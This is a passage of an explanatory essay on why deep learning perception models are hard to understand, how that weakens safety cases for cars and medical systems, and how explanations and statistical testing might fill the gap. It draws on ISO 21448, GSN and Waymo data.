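# Incomprehensible behaviour in machine learning systems and the use of explanations in safety cases

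## Learned models, safety cases and explanations

Machine learning is now used in cars, hospitals and aircraft, where a wrong output can injure or kill someone. Engineers must show that a learned model is safe enough before using it in these settings, but they often cannot say how it reaches its outputs. Safety engineers call a model's behaviour incomprehensible when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output well enough to identify its weaknesses and the causes of its failures.

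In many industries, the accepted way to show that a system is safe is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A model that nobody understands leaves gaps in this argument. Some engineers propose to fill them with explanations, which are accounts of what the model does and why, often produced by a second program. Whether explanations can fill these gaps is disputed, as is whether they give people good grounds to trust a model. Both disputes depend on how these models are made, how a safety case works and what an explanation is.

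### How a network gets its behaviour

A pedestrian detector is a program that receives a picture from a car's front camera and returns a box around each person in it. Nobody knows how to write such a program as a list of rules. A pedestrian may be wearing a raincoat, or standing half behind a van with the sun at her back, and the program receives only a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), at the car-parts supplier Bosch, observe in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that engineers can describe a road scene in words (the junction, the lights, the weather, who is on the road), but that the combinations of pixels are practically infinite, which makes a detailed specification impossible.

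So developers supply examples instead. They collect, say, 100,000 pictures, and people draw the correct boxes on each one. The developers then adjust a neural network, a program that does a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule such as setting negative sums to zero, and passes the results to the next layer. A detector can have millions of weights. They are typically random at the start, so the detector draws boxes in arbitrary places.

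A loss function measures how far the network's boxes lie from the ones people drew. Write f_w for the network with weights w, xᵢ for the i-th picture, yᵢ for its correct boxes and ℓ for the loss on one picture. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over all N pictures small:

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

For every weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times, on successive batches of pictures, until the loss stops falling.

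Developers normally divide their pictures into three sets. They use the training set to fix the weights, the validation set to choose between versions of the network, and the test set, which they hold back until the end, to estimate how the detector will do on new pictures. The estimate can be wrong because all three sets are samples from the world, as Abrecht and colleagues stress, and can share the same gaps. When electric scooters appeared on the streets, many detection datasets contained none, and a detector trained on them would generally class the rider as a pedestrian.

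The usual loss functions give each picture equal weight in the formula's average, whereas safety engineers calculate risk by multiplying how often a situation arises (exposure) by how bad the harm would be (severity). A rare picture of a child stepping out from between parked cars therefore counts no more than a picture of an adult on a distant pavement. Developers can correct for this by giving the dangerous cases more weight or adding more of them, but the method does not do so automatically.

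The trained detector is a file of numbers. In conventional software, an engineer can trace the car's braking to a line of code, and that line to a written requirement. Nobody chose the individual values in the detector, and reading them one by one does not explain why it drew any particular bounding box. Testing cannot cover every case either, because a greyscale image of one million pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^1,000,000 different forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits.

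### Failures without a fault

A detector can miss a person even when every part of it works as designed. The car industry's older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as hardware failures and software bugs. ISO (2022) published a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without such faults, and identified machine learning as an area where these hazards are especially relevant.

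In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency is a limitation that can lead to a hazard under certain conditions even when the system works as built. The limitation may be in the specification, as when a car cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it, or in technical performance, such as a sensor's limited range. A triggering condition is a real-world circumstance that causes the insufficiency to produce a wrong output. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign beside the highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

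Abrecht and colleagues apply the scheme to a missed stop sign. Suppose the training pictures contained no stop signs of a certain design, so the network does not reliably recognise them. This weakness is the functional insufficiency, and the Bosch researchers call its source, here the missing pictures, a safety concern. The car may drive for years without any consequence until it approaches a junction with a sign of that design, which is the triggering condition. The network reports no stop sign, and the car does not stop. If the network had mistaken the sign for another sign that also requires a stop, the output would still have been wrong, but the car would have stopped and no hazard would have followed.

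The same miss can also happen because someone has stuck a patch on the sign with a pattern designed to fool neural networks. More pictures of unusual signs would do little against that, but remedies include training on such patches and adding a second kind of sensor. Because the wrong output is identical in the two cases, Abrecht and colleagues want engineers to work from the underlying weakness rather than the list of errors. Finding that weakness is the difficult part in a network with millions of weights.

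### What a safety case is

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case in Britain to 1965, in the nuclear industry. Car makers, health services and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it. Safety cases are part of goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator states what the operator must achieve and the operator argues that it has done so, using evidence suited to its own system. The more general term, assurance case, covers the same kind of argument for any property, such as security. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an emerging consensus in industry and academia that assurance cases are the right tool for systems with learned components.

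The readers of a safety case are the system's developers and engineers, independent assessors, and the authorities who certify the product. They are supposed to keep reading it, because a safety case in the traditional industries runs from early development until the system goes out of service. Critics speak of "paper safety" when it degenerates into a document written to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues see a risk of this in the newer safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models. They think these safety cases concentrate on release and neglect the choices developers made before it.

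Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The best-known notation is Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s and which the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association, now maintains. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) teaches it with an imaginary factory press. Trimmed to two of its hazards, the argument looks like this:

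| Element | In the press argument |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The press is acceptably safe to operate in one named plant |
| Context of the claim | The design of the press, its operation, the plant |
| Strategy | Go through every identified operating hazard |
| Context of the strategy | The list of those hazards |
| Sub-claim 1 | There is sufficient protection against the plunger trapping an operator's hands |
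| Sub-claim 2 | There is sufficient protection against the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands |
| Evidence for sub-claim 2 | An inspection report on the design, including the safety cage around the motor, clutch and belts |

The argument runs from the bottom up. The report shows that the design is adequate and that a cage surrounds the belts, and the cage keeps hands out. If the plunger is also safe and the list of hazards is complete, the press is safe enough to run in that plant. The argument would need new work for another plant, because the context is part of the claim. In the full example, sub-claim 2 also rests on a second support, that the press halts if anyone tampers with the cage. This support has no evidence yet, only a note that it needs more explanation. GSN makes such gaps easy to see, but, as SCSC points out, it does not make an argument true.

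### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. Suppose an assessor visits the plant and hears that once a week the fitters take a panel off the cage to clean the belts without stopping the press. The inspection report may be accurate about the day of the inspection, but it no longer supports the claim that the cage keeps hands out of the machinery. Sub-claim 2 is therefore unsupported, and so is the top claim, which depends on it.

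Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out a procedure for such moments. The assessor attaches the doubt, as a defeater, to the exact part of the argument it concerns. Until someone investigates it, that part and everything above it that depends on it count as unsupported. If the investigation confirms the defeater, the engineers must change the argument, and perhaps the machine, unless they judge the flaw small enough to accept openly as a residual risk. The owner of the press might fit a switch that cuts the power whenever a panel is off, which would also supply the missing second support. If the investigation refutes the defeater, perhaps because the fitters lock the power off before they start, the original argument stands, and the defeater and its refutation stay on file for later assessors with the same doubt. Bloomfield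 and colleagues also want developers to deliberately raise doubts about their own case and investigate them rigorously, to guard against seeing only what confirms it.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), which tests whether a language model can help to write defeaters, lists three kinds. The first is a reason to think a claim is false, such as an operator having caught his hand in the belts. The second is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the inspector having examined an earlier version of the press. The third is a reason the conclusion does not follow even if the evidence is accepted. For example, the cage may be sound but have a gap at the bottom wide enough for an arm.

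The technical names for these kinds of defeater vary between sources, so it is safer to say what the defeater attacks. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) uses "undercutting" for evidence too weak to justify the required confidence, while others reserve the word for a faulty inference. SCSC concedes that its standard uses such terms in two different ways.

Engineers also differ on how far an open defeater undermines a case. In the software tool that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, it automatically leaves the top claim unsupported. SCSC leaves the matter to expert judgement. A claim that rests on a product's design, manufacturing process and field record, for example, might survive in a weaker form without the field record. The press argument could not be weakened in this way, because its strategy is to deal with every hazard, and one is enough for an operator to lose a hand. There is less disagreement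 about when a case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI, counts a case as incomplete until its authors have either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording defeaters, recommends writing down the reasoning behind each dismissal so that reviewers can check it. Its examples of a defeater's rationale include a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim, which was the problem with the cage.

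### Kinds of explanation

An engineer can look at the press's cage and see why it works. The nearest equivalent for a learned model is either a model simple enough to inspect in the same way or an explanation of a model that is not. Ward and Habli (2020) make this distinction in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, which proposes a reusable argument about whether a model is interpretable enough for its use.

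A transparent model is one that a person can follow directly. Ward and Habli suggest testing for this by asking whether a human could work out the model's output from its inputs in reasonable time. For example, a hospital score might give one point each for age over 65, rapid breathing and low blood pressure, with the nurse calling a doctor at two points. This score passes the test easily, but it may still be a learned model, since developers can choose the items and thresholds by fitting them to patient records.

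The pedestrian detector fails the test, so any account of its behaviour has to come from outside the model. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. One simple method covers a small patch of the picture with a grey square, runs the detector again, records how far its confidence drops, and repeats this across the picture. This produces a map of the regions that affected the detector's confidence for this picture, perhaps the legs and the outline of the head.

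That map is a local explanation because it accounts for one output. It is also an example of feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed. Another local explanation is the counterfactual, a changed input that would have produced a different output. For example, the detector would have found this pedestrian if their coat had been lighter.

A global explanation describes the whole model. To get one for the detector, an engineer could run it on thousands of pictures, describe each scene by a few properties such as the light, the distance and the height of the person, and fit a small decision tree that predicts when the detector will miss someone. One rule in the tree might be that the detector often misses people beyond 40 metres at night. The tree is a simpler model that approximates the detector.

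The hospital score needs no separate explainer, because its table of points is the global explanation and the sum for a particular patient is the local one. The detector's explanation is separate from its network and may not match it. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

Authors do not agree on the vocabulary. Ward and Habli note that people use "interpretability" for several distinct concepts. They use it for the whole field and reserve "explainable" for models analysed after the fact, while other writers treat the two words as synonyms. From here on, "transparent" and "post-hoc" mark the distinction, and "explanation" alone means any account of how a model gets from input to output. "Interpretable" and "explainable" keep the sense that the author under discussion gives them.

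## What incomprehensible behaviour is and how it weakens a safety case

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, a 2020 paper by Willers, Sudholt and two colleagues, all at Bosch, lists incomprehensible behaviour as one of nine safety concerns about the deep networks (networks with many layers) that automated cars use to perceive the road. Most of the nine are about data, tests or a changing world. For example, people may have labelled the pictures wrongly, or new kinds of vehicle may appear after training. The third concern, "incomprehensible behavior", is about the network itself, whose weaknesses the paper describes as difficult and sometimes infeasible to identify.

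Abrecht and colleagues later expanded the list to fourteen, using feedback from engineers in the field. They split one concern into four, widened two others and added two new ones, but left this one unchanged, under the name "incomprehensibility". *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey with contributors from Volkswagen, BMW, Audi and other companies, also covers it in its own chapter, separate from those on robustness and uncertainty.

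### Learned features and non-linear units

Abrecht and colleagues trace incomprehensibility to two sources. One is that training determines the network's features, which are the properties a detector calculates from a picture to decide whether it contains a person. Engineers used to design features by hand. An older pedestrian detector might count the edges running in each direction in every small block of the picture, because its designer reasoned that an upright body produces many vertical edges. If the detector missed a cyclist bent over the handlebars, the designer could make a good guess why.

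A network's features are whatever patterns of numbers lowered the loss during training. Abrecht and colleagues describe these features as mostly counterintuitive, especially when the input is raw pixels. Willers and colleagues warn that, because the network works on pixel values, its weaknesses may not correspond to anything in a human description of the scene.

The other source is the large number of non-linear units between the features and the output. In a plain weighted sum, each input has the same effect in every picture, and its weight shows what that effect is. The rule that sets negative sums to zero removes this simplicity. Let a be the amount of vertical edge in a picture and b its brightness, and let two units feed the output:

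output = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

If a is 5 and b is 3, raising a by 1 raises the output from 2 to 3. If a is 3 and b is 5, the same change lowers the output from 2 to 1. So even with two units, whether vertical edges count for or against a pedestrian depends on the values of a and b. Each unit is either on or off for a given picture. Twenty units can form more than a million on-off patterns, each with its own weighted sum, and a real detector has far more than 20 units.

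Willers and colleagues describe the result geometrically. A network that classifies pictures divides the space of all possible pictures into regions. These regions are non-convex, which means that a blend of two pictures from one region can fall outside it. They consider it largely impossible to say in words what such a region contains. They also point out that the same flexibility allows networks to solve problems that nobody can specify.

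Each source would do less damage on its own. A hospital score learned from patient records is still readable because its result is a short sum of its items. An engineer who fed hand-designed features into a large network would at least understand its inputs.

### One crossing, five concerns

Abrecht and colleagues accept that their concerns partly overlap, and several of them can lead a detector to miss the same pedestrian. They are easier to tell apart in a single scene, repeated with only one fault in the detector each time. In this scene, a car approaches a zebra crossing in light rain, and a man with an umbrella steps off the kerb.

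A machine learning system is brittle when changes to its input that preserve the meaning can cause large changes in its output. For example, a brittle detector might find a man in one video frame, lose him when a raindrop lands on the windscreen, and find him again a moment later. Abrecht and colleagues describe this kind of flicker across video frames, as well as a case in which adding a guitar to a picture of a monkey made a network report a person. A detector is still brittle even if its engineers know exactly why the raindrop affects it.

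If the problem is unreliable confidence, the detector misses the man and reports that the crossing is almost certainly empty. If it had reported low confidence, the car could have slowed down or given more weight to its radar. Softmax, the usual last step in a network, is part of the reason for such overconfidence. It converts the scores for a fixed list of classes into shares that add up to 1. An object that belongs to none of the classes still receives shares, and one of them can be close to 1.

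If the man is walking to a carnival on stilts, no one knows what the detector will do, because the training and test pictures contained nobody on stilts. This is the concern about rare cases, and it arises because the world is varied. Engineers with a fully readable set of rules could miss the same case, because they would have to think of stilts before they could check how the rules handle them.

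Training is underspecified when the pictures and the loss function do not determine which detector the developers will get. Suppose the developers train the detector twice on the same pictures, starting from different random weights. Both versions find 99 per cent of the people in the test set, but one tends to miss people with umbrellas, while the other tends to miss people beside parked vans. Abrecht and colleagues warn that two networks with equal scores can have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious.

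A detector's behaviour can be incomprehensible even when it performs well. Suppose it finds the man at the crossing in every frame, with well-founded confidence. It also detects people on stilts, and retraining produces the same behaviour. The engineers still cannot tell whether it relied on his legs, the umbrella or the white stripes under his feet. This causes no problem at the crossing, but when an assessor later asks whether the detector would have found him on a road without stripes, the engineers have only their test results to answer with.

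### A cause of harm or an obstacle to finding one

A model can be incomprehensible without failing, so incomprehensibility fits awkwardly into a list of sources of failure. Willers and colleagues accommodated it by defining a safety concern as an underlying issue that is either the direct root of a functional insufficiency or a black-box-like characteristic that makes safety hard to assess. Incomprehensible behaviour belongs to the second category. Abrecht and colleagues narrowed the definition to the source of a functional insufficiency, to match the chain of causes in ISO 21448. They still describe incomprehensibility as an obstacle, because it limits engineers' ability to understand where errors come from and argue that they have dealt with them.

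The older definition seems better here. Suppose two carmakers use the same detector with identical weights, and one has a complete and correct account of how it works while the other has none. Their cars will still fail to detect the same people on the same road, because understanding the detector doesn't change its output until someone acts on that understanding.

One can defend the narrower definition by counting causes that act through what engineers do. The carmaker with the account can work out which pedestrians the detector will miss, add suitable pictures and retrain, while its competitor sells cars with the flaw. Abrecht and colleagues write that safety concerns increase the likelihood of wrong outputs, and across many projects incomprehensibility probably does. Other items on their list need the same generous reading. Scoring a detector by its average performance, for example, can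 let a dangerous miss go unnoticed but doesn't cause the miss. They put that item in a category for analysis and evaluation, where incomprehensibility would arguably fit better than among the characteristics of the network. They also cite a scheme by Schwalbe and colleagues that lists "incorrect internal logic", which is a flaw in the network, as a separate insufficiency from "black-box nature", which leaves engineers unable to tell whether that flaw is there.

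The definition affects what counts as a remedy. If incomprehensibility causes failures, engineers should change the network and expect it to miss fewer pedestrians. If it hides the causes of failures, they need to know more about the network, and a remedy works when it helps them find weaknesses they would have overlooked. The only remedy that Willers and colleagues list for incomprehensibility is "gray-box" methods, such as highlighting the parts of a picture that influenced the network's output. These methods mostly add to what engineers know about the network.

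*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, 2024) bases its assurance method on showing that each concern is absent, and illustrates the method with a driverless regional train. For labelling errors, this could mean having people check the labels. For incomprehensibility, it would mean showing that somebody understands the network, and the result depends on who that is. Willers and colleagues call a network's features incomprehensible "for us", and Abrecht and colleagues call them counterintuitive "to humans", without saying which humans. The developers can read every weight, but they lack a person who can make use of them. An engineer who has worked with a detector for a year may correctly predict that it will struggle with umbrellas, while an outside assessor could not. Brittleness does not depend on the observer, since the raindrop has the same effect whoever is watching.

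A safety case depends on how well the people who write and check its argument understand the network. If only the developer understands it, the assessor has to take the developer's word for how it works, which may be reliable but is hard to verify. Even expert understanding has limits. In 2020, Willers and colleagues thought it hardly possible in the foreseeable future to make such a network fully transparent to anyone.

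Incomprehensibility can act as a defeater even when the detector is excellent and the test report is accurate. It weakens the inference from "the detector found the people in these pictures" to "the detector will find people on the road", but it is not evidence that the detector or the report is bad.

### Analyses that need a causal account

Safety engineers normally look for failures before they happen by reasoning about how the parts of a system work. Willers and colleagues write that incomprehensible behaviour impedes two such methods, fault tree analysis and common cause analysis.

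A fault tree starts from a hazard and works backwards through the events that could lead to it. Suppose the hazard is that a car does not brake for a pedestrian. Either the brakes fail, or the camera detector and the radar both miss her. The radar might miss her because dirt covers the sensor or because a cable has come loose. The engineers continue down each branch until they reach a cause they can prevent or whose frequency they know. The camera branch stops at "detector misses pedestrian" because engineers can hardly establish a causal relation between the pixels and the network's output, so they have no causes to list below it.

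Engineers can still use the rest of the tree to set a limit on how often the detector may fail, although it cannot show how those failures come about. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, assume that engineers can use fault trees to work out from a system-wide target how often a learned component may fail. Dong and colleagues also use fault trees to divide a system's safety target among its components.

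Common cause analysis looks for a single event that could defeat two safeguards at once. Suppose the camera detector and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million. If a tenth of the camera detector's misses come from a condition that also defeats the radar, both will miss the same person about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. For hardware, engineers look for a shared power supply or a shared mounting. If both safeguards are neural networks whose training data came from the same streets, the shared cause may be something missing from both datasets. Engineers who do not know what either network relies on will struggle to rule that out.

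Code review also loses most of its value. Reviewers can read the program that multiplies, adds and sets negative sums to zero, but the same program could detect pedestrians or cats, depending on its weights.

Engineers also trace each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it and to a test. In a network, the requirement "detect people in wheelchairs" can be traced only to the pictures of wheelchair users in the training set and to a test. Abrecht and colleagues note that developers can partly specify the data, the loss function and the layout of the network, but that this does not fully specify the resulting model. Tracing the requirement to the pictures therefore shows what the developers supplied, but not what the network learned from them.

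### The arithmetic of testing

Abrecht and colleagues conclude that, with these analyses cut short, evaluation consists mostly of statistical tests of a black box. This is unusual for software. Kläs and colleagues explain that existing safety standards set no probability targets for software because it does not fail at random. The same input in the same state always gives the same output. The usual approach is to prevent faults, remove them and limit their effects. A learned component is very likely to keep some faults despite this, so Kläs and colleagues think it reasonable to estimate how often it will receive an input that triggers one. This probability comes from which inputs occur, and the network itself may be completely deterministic.

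Suppose engineers want to show that the detector misses fewer than a fraction p of the pedestrians it meets. They run n independent trials and observe no misses. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. If one miss occurs, the engineers need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the one-in-a-million claim.

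The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces three million frames in 28 hours, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that finds a pedestrian in one will usually find her in the next. Those 28 hours may contain only a few thousand separate encounters with people.

Without common cause analysis, engineers need far more testing. Suppose the camera detector and the radar each complete 3,000 trials without a miss, enough to show that each misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. If engineers could also argue, from how the two devices work, that the misses are independent, these 6,000 trials would support a joint miss rate of about one in a million, at slightly lower confidence. Without that argument, they have to test the pair together, which takes three million trials.

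A component can pass a test despite some failures. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a component that recognises stop signs and may miss no more than 0.2 per cent of them without warning. They ask for 99.99 per cent confidence that the component meets this limit and suppose a test set of 100,000 pictures. A rate of 0.2 per cent would mean 200 misses, but the component must have fewer than 149 to pass, because one with a somewhat higher miss rate could get below 200 by luck.

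The numbers are far larger for a whole car, as Kalra and Paddock showed in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their rates of fatal and less serious accidents were no higher than those of American drivers in 2013. The distances in the table are for 95 per cent confidence, and the times assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

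| Human rate per 100 million miles | To show a rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | To measure the cars' own rate to within 20% | To show a rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths: 1.09 | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries: 77 | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
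| Reported crashes: 190 | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the 3/p rule, with p at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

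By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the company that Google's project became, had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, including 50 million in the last three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. This is close to the required 275 million, but that figure assumes that nobody died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison would probably include this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to give a separate figure for fatal crashes.

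More frequent events already provide enough data for statistical comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, compared about 50 million of Waymo's miles with human driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

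Most of this evidence arrived after the cars were carrying passengers, but a safety case has to justify putting them on the road. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that a fleet of 10,000 cars could drive in six weeks a distance that would take 100 cars over 12 years. A company can have a fleet of that size only after someone has accepted that the cars are safe enough.

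### When the tests do not resemble the road

These calculations assume that the tests fairly sample the conditions in which people will use the system. Dong and colleagues call the pattern of use the operational profile, and stress that reliability depends on it. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. If a tenth of the test encounters are at night, the overall miss rate is about 0.11 per cent. If a taxi company has half its encounters at night, the same detector would miss about 0.5 per cent of pedestrians, nearly five times the rate in the tests.

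The engineers can correct for darkness because they know that it matters. They can measure the two rates separately and weight them for each customer. Incomprehensibility makes this correction unreliable, because the engineers do not know everything that affects the network's behaviour. The test pictures and the taxi company's streets may differ in many ways, and a difference nobody would think to record, such as the texture of the road surface, could change the miss rate.

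Waymo's figures have limits of this kind. auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports the company's warnings that its service areas get practically no snow, and that its comparison with human drivers cannot account for every difference, such as the time of day. The comparison also leaves out motorways. The results are good evidence about driving on those streets in that weather, but weak evidence about driving on mountain roads in winter.

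Adding more dangerous situations to the tests does not solve the problem. Dong and colleagues distinguish tests that estimate how often a system will fail from tests that try to expose as many failures as possible. A test set full of children running out between parked cars helps find weaknesses, but such situations are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so the failure rate on the test set is a poor estimate of the rate on the road. Willers and colleagues raise the same difficulty and add that meeting enough rare situations by chance would take more driving than is practically possible.

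Kläs and colleagues show how to include the mismatch in the calculation. Their stop-sign component is meant for public streets in Germany, but a car may cross into France, or the authorities may redesign the sign. Because engineers cannot test every situation outside the intended scope, Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that the component always fails there. The probability of a dangerous miss is then at most

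t · (1 − u) + u

where t is the upper limit on the miss rate from the tests and u is the share of use outside the intended scope. If u is 0.05 per cent, t must be about 0.15 per cent for the total to stay within 0.2 per cent. With the same 100,000 pictures, this lowers the permitted number of misses from 148 to a little over 100. If u is above 0.2 per cent, or one sign in 500, no test result can meet the target. Engineers usually cannot calculate u from statistics alone, and have to rely partly on the estimates of experts.

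### What an explanation would have to add

Engineers in other fields also test a few cases and make claims about many more. If a steel cable holds ten tonnes, they expect it to hold any lighter load, because they know that the stress in a cable rises with the load. Engineers have no comparable knowledge for inferring the result of one pedestrian detector test from another, and a detector that finds a man at 40 metres may miss him at 30.

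An explanation would strengthen a safety case only if it gave a reason to expect correct behaviour beyond the tests. If the engineers could show that their detector responds to the outline of a body and ignores the ground beneath it, their tests on zebra crossings would also be evidence about roads without stripes. Networks sometimes learn to rely on the wrong cue, and if the engineers found that the detector relied on the stripes, they would know which pictures to add and where the car should not yet drive. A map of the important regions in one frame is not enough for either purpose, because other regions may matter in the next frame.

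A simple calculation shows how much such a reason could be worth. Dong and colleagues describe earlier work of theirs that used Bayes' rule to combine prior knowledge about a learned component with data from the road, but did not discuss where that knowledge would come from. They now take it from measurements of robustness, and a sound explanation could in principle play the same part. Suppose that a detector is either sound, and never fails, or has a hidden flaw that makes it fail once in 10,000 pictures. After n tests without a failure,

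odds of a flaw = odds before testing × 0.9999^n

Engineers who start out thinking the two possibilities equally likely need about 29,000 clean tests to be 95 per cent sure that the detector is sound. If an explanation justifies starting out 90 per cent sure, they need about 7,500. If it justifies starting out 95 per cent sure, they need no tests, and the safety claim depends entirely on the explanation being correct.

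## How a safety case argues from explanations

In a safety case, an explanation can support the claim that a model is interpretable enough for a particular group of people, such as the doctors who act on its advice. It can also support the claim that the model meets a safety requirement, such as missing fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. Either claim can be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse. A nurse can add up a hospital score in her head, but if its threshold is too high, staff who rely on it may send home patients who need care. A pedestrian detector may meet its target even if nobody understands it, and a large enough test would show that it does.

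A safety claim depends on a claim about understanding when a person's understanding is one of the safeguards. If a hospital relies on its doctors to catch a model's mistakes, the safety claim needs a sub-claim that they can follow the model well enough to do so. In a driverless car, no person checks the pedestrian detector's output before the car brakes, so an explanation can help only if engineers and assessors learn something about the detector from it.

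### Interpretable enough for whom

Ward and Habli propose an assurance case pattern in the form of a GSN argument with blanks. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and developers must specify the model, the kind of interpretability and the context. They first have to ask why the project needs interpretability. Ward gives two possible answers in *Interpretability requirements*. A project may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, or it may be unable to tolerate any accident and may prioritise transparency because it lets people predict what the model will do.

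The pattern divides the top claim into three: the developers have chosen the right method, they provide its results in the right context, and they present them in the right format.

An explanation method is suitable if it gives the right type of explanation with enough fidelity. If the claim is that reasons for individual decisions will be available after an accident, a decision tree that summarises the whole model is the wrong type. Ward and Habli warn that an explanation can satisfy its readers without matching the model. They also cite earlier research on how even high-fidelity explanations can mislead. Such an explanation may not capture causes, or it may change greatly when the input changes slightly. Several quite different explanations may also fit the model equally well. For example, if every crossing in the test pictures has both white stripes and a lowered kerb, a tree that splits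 on stripes will match the detector's outputs as well as one that splits on kerbs.

The context of an explanation is when and where it is given, and to whom. A diagnostic tool may need to give doctors an explanation with every diagnosis, while a driverless car may need to give one only after an incident. An explanation that engineers can produce only in their office is no use to a doctor in a clinic. Developers mostly need an explanation of the whole model so they can predict where it will fail, while users need the reasons for one decision.

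An explanation's format also has to suit its audience. A table of 400 attribution scores could be the right type of explanation, faithful and on time, and still be useless to a doctor with four minutes per patient.

The audience for an explanation can include the people who judge the safety case. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) argues that what developers, assessors and decision-makers understand about a system should be an explicit part of the decision, and open to assessment like the other parts. He is concerned that automated tools will produce assurance documents that look coherent but that nobody understands. A safety case could address this concern by using Ward and Habli's pattern and naming the assessor as the audience.

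### Two networks and a map of the eye

Ward and Habli apply their pattern to a DeepMind system that reads retinal scans. One neural network turns the scan into a map of tissue types. A second uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels. Ward and Habli presume that the designers could have reached the same accuracy without the map, but think it helps clinicians understand the system's logic, because clinicians also work from scan to map to diagnosis.

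| Part of the pattern | The retinal argument |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The logic of the two-network system is transparent to retinal clinicians |
| Right type of method | The system follows the same steps as the clinicians |
| Sufficient fidelity | The explanation of the system's logic is that logic itself |
| Right time and setting | The map appears with each diagnosis, in the clinic |
| Right audience | Retinal clinicians, who need to understand and trust the prediction |
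| Right format | The map is of a kind clinicians already use |
| Evidence | The map and the structure of the system |

Ward and Habli call this method "by definition faithful". That is correct as far as the order of the steps goes, because the second network makes its diagnosis from the map, so nobody has to measure how well a separate explainer matches the system.

Knowing the order of the networks helps locate a mistake. Suppose the system clears a patient who has fluid under the retina. If the map omits fluid that a doctor can see on the scan, the error is in the first network, and if the map is right, the error is in the second. Doctors already have the skills to catch the first kind of mistake.

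However, the definition covers only the order. Nobody can say why the first network marked one patch as fluid and the next as healthy tissue. If the map is correct but the diagnosis is wrong, a doctor can't explain how the second network got from one to the other. That network may depend on something no doctor would consider, such as the ragged edges that one make of scanner leaves on the map. Ward and Habli acknowledge that neither network is interpreted, but their diagram includes the claim that the map allows clinicians to "understand decisions". It would be safer to claim that clinicians can see how the system labelled the tissue and check the labels against the scan.

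The evidence is also thin. The map and the structure of the system show that an explanation exists and reaches the clinic, but not that doctors who have the map catch more of the system's mistakes. Showing that would require a trial with doctors. Even a successful trial wouldn't show how often the system is wrong, so a safety case would need separate evidence of its error rate.

### Evidence at each stage of development

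The use of an explanation in supporting the second claim, that the model meets a safety requirement, depends on when engineers obtain it. Ward and Habli recommend issuing the safety case in several versions as the model develops, and they list what explanations could contribute to each.

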